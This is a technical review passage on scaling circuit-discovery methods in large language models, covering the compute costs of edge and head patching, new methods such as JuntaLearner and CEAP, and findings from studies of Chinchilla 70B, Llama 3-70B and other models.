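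Unlike ACDC and Edge Pruning, EAP evaluates each edge as if the rest of the model were intact, which probably explains much of its disadvantage on GPT-2 small. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) tries to allow for interactions by changing EAP's backward pass, but Zhang and Wang class this method among the local corrections they found inadequate. Their own correction leaves out interactions between patched components, because the number of calculations needed to measure them grows with the square of the number of components.

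### Searching over sets of heads

A method published in October 2026 evaluates sets directly. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, call it JuntaLearner. It gives each attention head a trainable number that controls how likely the head is to be drawn, then repeats three steps:

1. Draw several sets of k heads.
2. Corrupt each set as a whole and measure how far the logit difference falls.
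3. Use the gradient to make heads from the more damaging sets more likely to be drawn.

The set size k shrinks during training. On Llama 3.1-8B it goes from 142 to 71, 43, 21 and finally 7. Large sets can capture a head together with its backups, and smaller ones help separate the important heads from those that only appeared in the same sets.

Training JuntaLearner for T steps, with B sets per step and P prompt pairs, takes T × B × P forward and backward passes. Unlike with individual patching, this number doesn't depend on how many heads the model has. On Llama 3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, JuntaLearner took 14–16 minutes on the slowest task, while individual patching took 97 minutes. On the two smaller models tested, JuntaLearner was 2 to 8 times slower than patching.

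The table averages results over five tasks in each of three models, including Llama 3.1-8B. "Damage" is the share of the behaviour lost when the circuit is corrupted, and "specific damage" is that share minus the average harm to other tasks. Higher is better for all three scores, which give small circuits more weight than the earlier benchmark does.

| Method | Damage | Faithfulness | Specific damage |
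|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Patching each head | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

JuntaLearner clearly beats the gradient methods but only matches individual patching, so its main advantage over patching on a large model is speed. Choosing the best settings for each task raised its scores to 0.67, 0.61 and 0.54, but on Llama this meant trying 24 to 44 configurations per task. At 15 minutes each, that would take 6 to 11 hours per task, much longer than patching every head.

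JuntaLearner can also hold later components at their clean values, so that backups can't compensate for a corrupted head. Without this step, the backup name movers in GPT-2 small scored 0.74 and the regular name movers scored 0.14. Averaging over many choices of which components to hold fixed reversed the order, with the backups at 0.60 and the regular name movers at 1.16. But holding all the eligible components fixed lowered all three scores on both GPT-2 small and Llama, and JuntaLearner skips the step by default on Llama.

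JuntaLearner's time advantage should grow with model size. If it needed only as many passes on Llama 3-70B as on the 8B model, and each pass took 70/8 = 8.75 times as long, it would take about 15 × 8.75 ≈ 131 minutes. Patching all 5,120 heads, five times as many as in the 8B model, would take 97 × 5 × 8.75 ≈ 4,240 minutes, or 71 hours. Nobody has tested whether the same number of passes is enough for that many heads. The main experiments covered only attention heads, and the method ranks nodes without finding the edges between them.

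### Cheap scores as filters

A fast method can be useful even when its scores are inaccurate. If a lenient threshold keeps the important edges, researchers can use a slower method to select from the edges that remain. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running EAP before Edge Pruning for this reason, and HAP later used this approach.

It is uncertain what share of the edges the filter must keep, but the Pythia results suggest it might be around 20%. In Llama 3-70B that would be 7.9 million edges, and testing them with ACDC would still take 7.9 million × 4.48 GPU-seconds ≈ 9,900 GPU-hours. A filter this loose helps Edge Pruning more than ACDC, because the number of training steps in Edge Pruning doesn't depend on the number of edges. Larger models tend to use a smaller share of their edges for a task, though, so a stricter filter might work at 70 billion parameters.

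Researchers can also check individual estimates for errors. Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score, which divides the size of the second-order correction by the size of the original estimate. If EAP estimates an effect of −3.5 and the correction is 0.5, the score is 0.5 / 3.5 ≈ 0.14, so the estimate is probably close. A score near 1 means that the error may be as large as the estimate. They screen every component with a gradient and correct only those with high reliability scores. For a short list of candidates, direct patching is still simpler.

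Repeating a search on fresh prompts shows how much the result depends on the sample. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) introduces CEAP, a method that reduces the variation between samples without adding passes. CEAP multiplies each gradient by the change in the activation at that step and adds the results, whereas EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change. Suppose an activation goes from 0 to 4 to 5, with gradients of 1 and 3. EAP-IG gives 5 × (1 + 3)/2 = 10, while CEAP gives 4 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 7.

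Wu and colleagues ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful. They also found that sentences with different templates can use almost entirely different edges. Repeated searches should therefore use the same templates, or real differences between circuits will look like errors. But agreement between searches doesn't prove that a circuit is complete, since a method that misses backup heads may miss them every time.

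### What cannot be checked at 70 billion parameters

Checking the faithfulness of a finished circuit in Llama 3-70B takes seconds, and patching each edge in a 1,500-edge circuit takes about 1.9 GPU-hours for 200 prompt pairs. These tests can detect an unfaithful circuit or an edge that has no effect on its own, but they can't identify important edges missing from the circuit.

Patching a random sample of the discarded edges would probably not find any important ones. Suppose the search missed 1,500 important edges among the model's 39.7 million. Patching 1,000 random edges would take 1.2 GPU-hours and find, on average, 1,000 × 1,500 / 39.7 million ≈ 0.04 of them. Testing every edge individually would take at least 49,000 GPU-hours and could still miss edges that compensate for each other when only one is patched. Finding those would require testing edges in pairs, and there are about 7.9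 × 10¹⁴ pairs, far too many to test. Even testing every pair of heads and MLPs would take 13.5 million passes over the prompts, or about 16,800 GPU-hours.

If a method finds no small, faithful circuit in such a model, researchers therefore have no exhaustive search to show whether one exists. The model might spread the computation over many edges, or the method might have chosen edges badly, as EAP-IG did on Llama 3-8B.

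*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* examined 129 models with known circuits, built by the Tracr compiler, and found essentially no interaction between any component and the rest of the model in 99 of them. Methods that score components one at a time are therefore likely to look more accurate on these models than they would be on a trained model with 70 billion parameters.

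## What has been found in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a circuit analysis of a 70-billion-parameter model and reported that existing tools scale to that size. The claim that circuit analysis scales can mean that the tools run on a large model, that the circuits they find are small, that people can work out what the components do, or that the explanation holds on inputs not used to find it. Published studies give good evidence that the tools run, but only partial evidence that the explanations hold on new inputs.

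### Picking a letter in Chinchilla 70B

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examines how DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B answers multiple-choice questions from the knowledge test MMLU. A model has to know which answer is right and then give its letter. The table shows the accuracy of three Chinchilla models, scored first on the letter they prefer and then on the answer text, where guessing would give 25% in either case.

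| Parameters | Letter | Answer text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model encodes some of the answers but can't give the matching letters. The same gap appeared on questions that need no knowledge, such as which of four options matches a given word fragment. Only the 70B model beat chance, so nobody could have found this circuit in the smaller versions. Lieberum and colleagues studied how the model picks the letter but not how it arrives at the answer.

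Chinchilla has 80 layers with 64 heads each, the same as Llama 3-70B, so its full graph also has about 39.7 million edges. Lieberum and colleagues avoided searching it by starting at the output. If the divisor in the last normalisation step stays fixed, the logits are a sum of separate contributions from every head and MLP. One ordinary forward pass therefore gives the direct effect of every component:

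direct effect = W × (output of the component) / r

W contains the output weights for the letters A, B, C and D, and r is the divisor. They then subtracted the average over the four letters. If a head adds 2 to the correct letter's logit and 0.4 to each of the others, the average is 0.8 and the head's net effect is 1.2. For 5,200 components, four letters and vectors with 8,192 entries, this step takes 5,200 × 4 × 8,192 × 2 ≈ 341 million FLOPs per prompt, compared with 140 billion for running the model on a single token.

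On average over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 attention heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. Later components may cancel a direct effect, so Lieberum and colleagues patched each of these 45 to measure its total effect. The table estimates the computation saved by patching only these components, assuming 128 prompts of 110 tokens and the usual 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOPs per second.

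| Procedure | Passes over the prompts | GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effects of all heads and MLPs | 1 | 5 seconds |
| Patching the top 45 | 45 | 4 minutes |
| Patching all heads and MLPs | 5,200 | 7 hours |
| Patching every edge | 39.7 million | 54,000 hours |

The direct and total effects agreed only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and one head in layer 24 had a large total effect but a small direct one. Ranking by direct effect would miss a head like this if its direct effect were slightly smaller.

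Lieberum and colleagues also patched all 45 components together, replacing their activations with those from a prompt with a different answer. The model switched to the other prompt's answer and recovered most of its normal accuracy. The 45 components are therefore enough to carry the answer, but they may not be the whole circuit. Any set of components that all the relevant information passes through would give the same result, even if it only relayed an answer computed in earlier layers.

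### From the letter back to the answer

The attention patterns of the 32 heads fell into rough groups. "Correct letter" heads attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it to the output. A second group attends to all four letters about equally, and a third nearly always attends to the same letter. A fourth group attends to the last few tokens and may amplify information already there.

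Lieberum and colleagues patched the edges from earlier components into the correct letter heads' queries at the last token to find out what determines where these heads attend. The correct letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40, so only about 40 × 65 = 2,600 heads and MLPs can feed into it. This edge search covers a few chosen targets instead of every node in the model.

The search found that the head in layer 24 attends to the text of the right answer and brings information about it to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it to find the matching letter. How the layer-24 head identifies the right answer remained unknown. The information about which letter each correct letter head is copying comes from a diffuse set of MLPs, and the set differs from head to head.

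### Three dimensions and random letters

Lieberum and colleagues then asked what information the correct letter heads compare. They collected queries and keys from 1,024 prompts, subtracted the averages, and used a singular value decomposition to find the directions of greatest variance. Each query or key has 128 entries, but three directions captured 65–80% of the variance. When they reduced the queries and keys to these three directions, the heads affected the answer just as much as before.

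The keys form four clusters, one for each letter, and the centres of four clusters always fit into three dimensions once their average has been subtracted. Any head that distinguishes four letters could therefore give this three-dimensional result. The experiment does show that the heads can do this task without the other 125 dimensions.

The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". If so, the heads should work equally well with other labels. Changing the punctuation between the answers or deleting the prompt's opening sentence made no significant difference. But the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss when random capital letters such as O, E, B and P replaced A, B, C and D. With the labels 1 to 4, Chinchilla did the task poorly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

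The explanation is therefore only partly right. The heads seem to use both the position in the list and something specific to the letters A to D. Lieberum and colleagues could not make sense of some other results, such as nearly all of the 45 components having a negative total effect when the right answer was B. They call their results noisy and at times contradictory, and describe the work as labour-intensive.

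### What later studies searched

Since then, researchers studying large models have mostly saved computation in a similar way, by patching heads, MLPs or whole residual-stream vectors instead of searching all the connections between them.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in Llama 3-8B, Llama 3-70B and two older models. They patched every head and MLP separately at each token. The 70B model has 5,200 heads and MLPs, and these prompts have four tokens, which gives 5,200 × 4 = 20,800 nodes. Patching every node on 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations takes 20,800 × 400 × 4 × 140 billion ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or 3.2 GPU-hours. Nikankin and colleagues then patched single neurons at the last token.

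Testing coarser units makes even larger models manageable. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) used stories in which two characters each fill a container, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. They replaced the entire residual-stream vector at chosen tokens, one layer at a time, so an experiment on Llama 3-70B tests 80 places instead of thousands. With 80 pairs of stories, and assuming each story is 200 tokens long, the experiment takes 80 layers × 80 pairs × 200 tokens × 140 billion FLOPs per token ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, or about 7.5 GPU-minutes. Prakash and colleagues ran this model on two 80 GB GPUs and used the shared service NDIF to repeat the experiments on Llama 3.1-405B.

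In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied models that write out a logical deduction. At each step, the model chooses a known fact, decides whether it needs another, and chooses a rule to apply. Nguyen and colleagues changed the facts or rules in the prompt and patched each attention head at the token just before one of these choices. Their largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 3 billion parameters per token.

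In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) patched heads in models that can process images. The model receives two pictures that share a made-up name and a size pattern, such as small, large, small. It then chooses which of two new pictures has that name. One repeats the size pattern with new shapes, and the other reuses the old shapes in a different pattern. The main experiments used Gemma 4 26B, and the researchers found a similar organisation in the 31B model.

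Studies of learned features have used smaller models, partly because each layer needs a trained transcoder. Hanna and Ameisen looked for planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used attribution graphs to detect mistakes in the written reasoning of Llama 3.1-8B (*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*).

| Study | Largest model | Method and units | Main result |
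|---|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | Chinchilla 70B | Direct effects of 5,200 heads and MLPs, then patching of 45 | Heads that find and copy the right letter |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3-70B | Patching of heads and MLPs at each token, then neurons | Many simple rules of thumb for arithmetic |
| Prakash and colleagues | Llama 3.1-405B | Patching of residual-stream vectors, layer by layer | Two-stage lookup of what a character believes |
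| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Patching of heads | About 3% of heads control each choice |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | Patching of heads | Separate heads for patterns and for objects |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3 14B | Attribution graphs of transcoder features | Planning of the next word, little planning of whole lines |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3.1-8B | Attribution graphs of transcoder features | Graphs of wrong steps differ from those of right ones |

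None of these studies searched all the edges between heads and MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues drew graphs with edges only between heads they had already selected. They also let everything between two connected heads change, so an edge can stand for an indirect influence through other heads or MLPs.

Among the studies discussed so far, the largest model with a full edge-level search is CodeLlama-13B, in a 2024 study, although larger examples may exist. The largest model with every head and MLP patched is Llama 3-70B, and the largest with whole residual-stream vectors patched is Llama 3.1-405B. In April 2026, Hanna and Ameisen described their work as the largest feature-circuit study of open models. Anthropic has traced features in Claude 3.5 Haiku but has not published that model's size.

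### How small the circuits are

How small a circuit is depends on whether researchers count its components or its neurons. The circuit found in Chinchilla has 45 components, less than 1% of the model's attention heads and MLPs, but 13 of them are MLPs, which together contain about 426,000 neurons (13 × 32,768).

In Llama 3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found an arithmetic circuit with few attention heads but most of the MLPs. The circuit was still highly faithful when they kept only the 200 most important neurons in each MLP in the second half of the model, about 1.5% of that MLP's neurons. That leaves 3,200 neurons across 16 layers for each operation, about 45% of which are unique to that operation. In the 70B model, they again found a few heads, all the MLP layers and a sparse set of neurons.

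The circuit of heads and MLPs in the 8B model had a faithfulness of 0.96, but this measure is lenient. It divides the right answer's logit by the highest logit of any token, then rescales the result so that a model with every component ablated scores zero. If the right answer has a logit of 19 and a wrong answer has 20, the ratio before rescaling is 0.95, even though the circuit would give the wrong answer.

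For some decisions, a few heads seem to be enough. Nguyen and colleagues restored the 30 most important of Llama 3.1-8B's 1,024 heads in a corrupted run, which recovered nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a fact or a rule. In all five models, restoring the same proportion of heads recovered about 60–85% of the logit difference for deciding when to stop adding facts. A single head in Llama accounted for more than 30% of the effect on choosing a rule.

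The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were harder to isolate. Restoring the top 30 usually had a much weaker effect, and corrupting them often did little damage, probably because other heads carry the same information. So the circuit for a decision can look small when the search covers only its last stage, as in Chinchilla. Nguyen and colleagues also left out MLPs, so their 3% is a share of the heads, not the whole model.

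Edge-level circuits in large models have many more parts than head-level circuits, with more than 1,000 edges in CodeLlama-13B and 5,000 for a single question in Llama 3-8B. These edge counts are consistent with the small head counts, because 30 heads can have more than a thousand query, key and value connections among them.

### What researchers could explain

The study with the coarsest units gives the clearest explanation. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains. Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second. The token for each drink also stores the labels of its character and container. To answer, the model finds the drink whose stored labels match Carla and the cup, and retrieves that drink's label, "second". It then uses this label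 to look up the word "coffee".

This hypothesis can be tested with a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. If the model's last token contains only the label "first" at some layer, copying that token's vector into the original story should produce "beer". This would be unlikely to happen by chance, because "beer" is the right answer in neither story. Patching Llama 3-70B at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", while the same patch after layer 56 produced "tea". The model therefore seems to turn the label into a word between layers 52 and 56.

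An experiment like this tests a prediction about what information is present at a given layer, so it doesn't need a list of heads or edges. But someone has to think of the hypothesis first, and the result doesn't show which heads perform the lookup. Prakash and colleagues identified likely heads in the 70B model by comparing their weights with the relevant directions in the residual stream. This is weaker evidence than patching the heads would provide.

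Arithmetic has a much less tidy explanation, in which many neurons each add a little to the right answer and together usually make it the most likely one. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each important neuron's activation for different pairs of numbers. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond to even numbers or to particular digits. A program that matched neurons to such rules classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation in Llama 3-8B.

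To test the rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts where the rule applied, and fell less on prompts where it did not. In both the 8B and 70B models, switching off neurons matched to a particular prompt also damaged the answer much more than switching off neurons for unrelated rules.

Studies using other methods have found similar rules in Llama models of this size. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) split the attention layers of Llama 3.1-8B into simpler units and found that the units fetch the numbers using a collection of unrelated rules. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons in Llama 3-8B for units, tens and hundreds, including one neuron that responds when the result ends in 6.

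However, knowing which rules apply to a prompt isn't enough to predict whether the model will answer correctly. The prompts it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, although Nikankin and colleagues had expected errors to occur where too few rules applied. The neurons did add slightly less to the right answer's logit on the prompts the model got wrong.

Learned features can give more readable explanations. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that comes after it. In the 14B model, a feature for "accountant" is already active at "is" and activates other features that favour "an". Setting such planning features to zero made the model worse at producing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the failures. Neither change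 had much effect when the right word was "a", which the models tend to choose by default.

An explanation can also suggest how to correct a model's mistake. When asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama 3.1-8B added 5 and 9 correctly, then multiplied the result by 7 too early. Zhao and colleagues found a highly active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another mistake by strengthening a feature that was too weak. They present these individual cases as a proof of concept.

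### Whether the explanations hold on new inputs

A circuit can keep working on new inputs even if the explanation of it is wrong, so it matters what a test changes and measures. Many of these studies test their circuits on new prompts from the same template. This guards against chance results, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem with Chinchilla's letters, which appeared only when the researchers changed the labels.

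Prakash and colleagues tested their account on BigToM, an existing set of stories about beliefs. In Llama 3-70B, the label for the right answer appeared at the last token in layers 33 to 51, almost the same layers as in their own stories. The general account still held, but the model stored the information in quite different directions of the residual stream, so a tool that monitored or edited the original directions would probably have failed. The researchers could not repeat all their experiments because of how BigToM is structured.

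The study also found evidence for the same mechanism in Llama 3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, but limited compute ruled out a search for the directions in the 405B model. Agreement between three models from two families is stronger evidence than most circuit studies offer. In harder stories, with three characters who can sometimes see each other's actions, none of the three models answered reliably, so there was no consistent behaviour to explain.

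The reasoning heads were also important outside the prompts used to find them. Nguyen and colleagues switched off about 3% of all heads, chosen from the heads found for all three decisions, and tested the models on two established sets of logic problems. With ordinary written reasoning, accuracy fell to near chance on one set and nearly to zero on the other. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads had little effect.

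This shows that the heads matter on those problems, but not that they perform the function the researchers attributed to them. The same ablation also lowered MMLU scores, although by less, so some of the heads probably have more general uses. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in scores may come from setting the heads' outputs to zero instead of using realistic values.

The neurons used for arithmetic have to be identified separately for each operation. *Modular Arithmetic* compared the top 100 neurons for each digit position in addition and subtraction, in layers 15 to 17 of Llama 3-8B, and found overlaps of 1% to 32%. The general idea of combining simple rules still applies to both operations.

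Planning varied even more between tasks. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete rhyming couplets and changed the features that represent the rhyme at the end of the first line. The 8B and 14B models then often ended the second line with the new rhyme. But the words leading up to it didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the original words did, so the models showed little sign of planning the line around its ending. Anthropic researchers had earlier found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Finding a mechanism in one model, or for one kind of planning, therefore doesn't establish that it exists in another.

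Zhao and colleagues measured transfer between tasks directly. They built an attribution graph for each step of Llama's reasoning and summarised it with statistics such as the number of active features and the density of connections. They trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from these statistics. The table gives the classifier's area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. The baseline is the best of ten methods that use only the model's output probabilities or its raw activations.

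| Tested on | Baseline | Trained on the same task | Trained on one other task | Trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.46–0.62 | 0.65 |
| Arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.91 |
| School word problems | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.44–0.57 | 0.71 |

The graphs contain useful information about mistakes, but a classifier trained on a different task usually does worse than the baseline. Even on arithmetic, where the method works best, a classifier that catches 95% of the wrong steps also flags 37% of the right ones.

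Zhao and colleagues also think the method takes too much computation for routine use. Tracing back from 7,500 features over 200 tokens would take 7,500 × 200 × 2 × 8 billion = 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, or about 60 GPU-seconds for each reasoning step. An ordinary forward pass over the same text takes less than a hundredth of a second.

Minegishi and colleagues found three heads in Gemma 4 26B that support choosing the picture with the matching pattern. Switching them off lowered performance on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, by more than switching off three random heads. On the original task, it reduced the model's accuracy to chance when the model answered directly. But when the model wrote out its reasoning first, it chose the matching pattern every time, even without the three heads. The circuit explained the model's direct answers, but the model could reach the same answer another way. To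 explain a model that normally reasons in writing, researchers would therefore have to search for circuits while it does so, with much longer prompts and a new prediction at every token.
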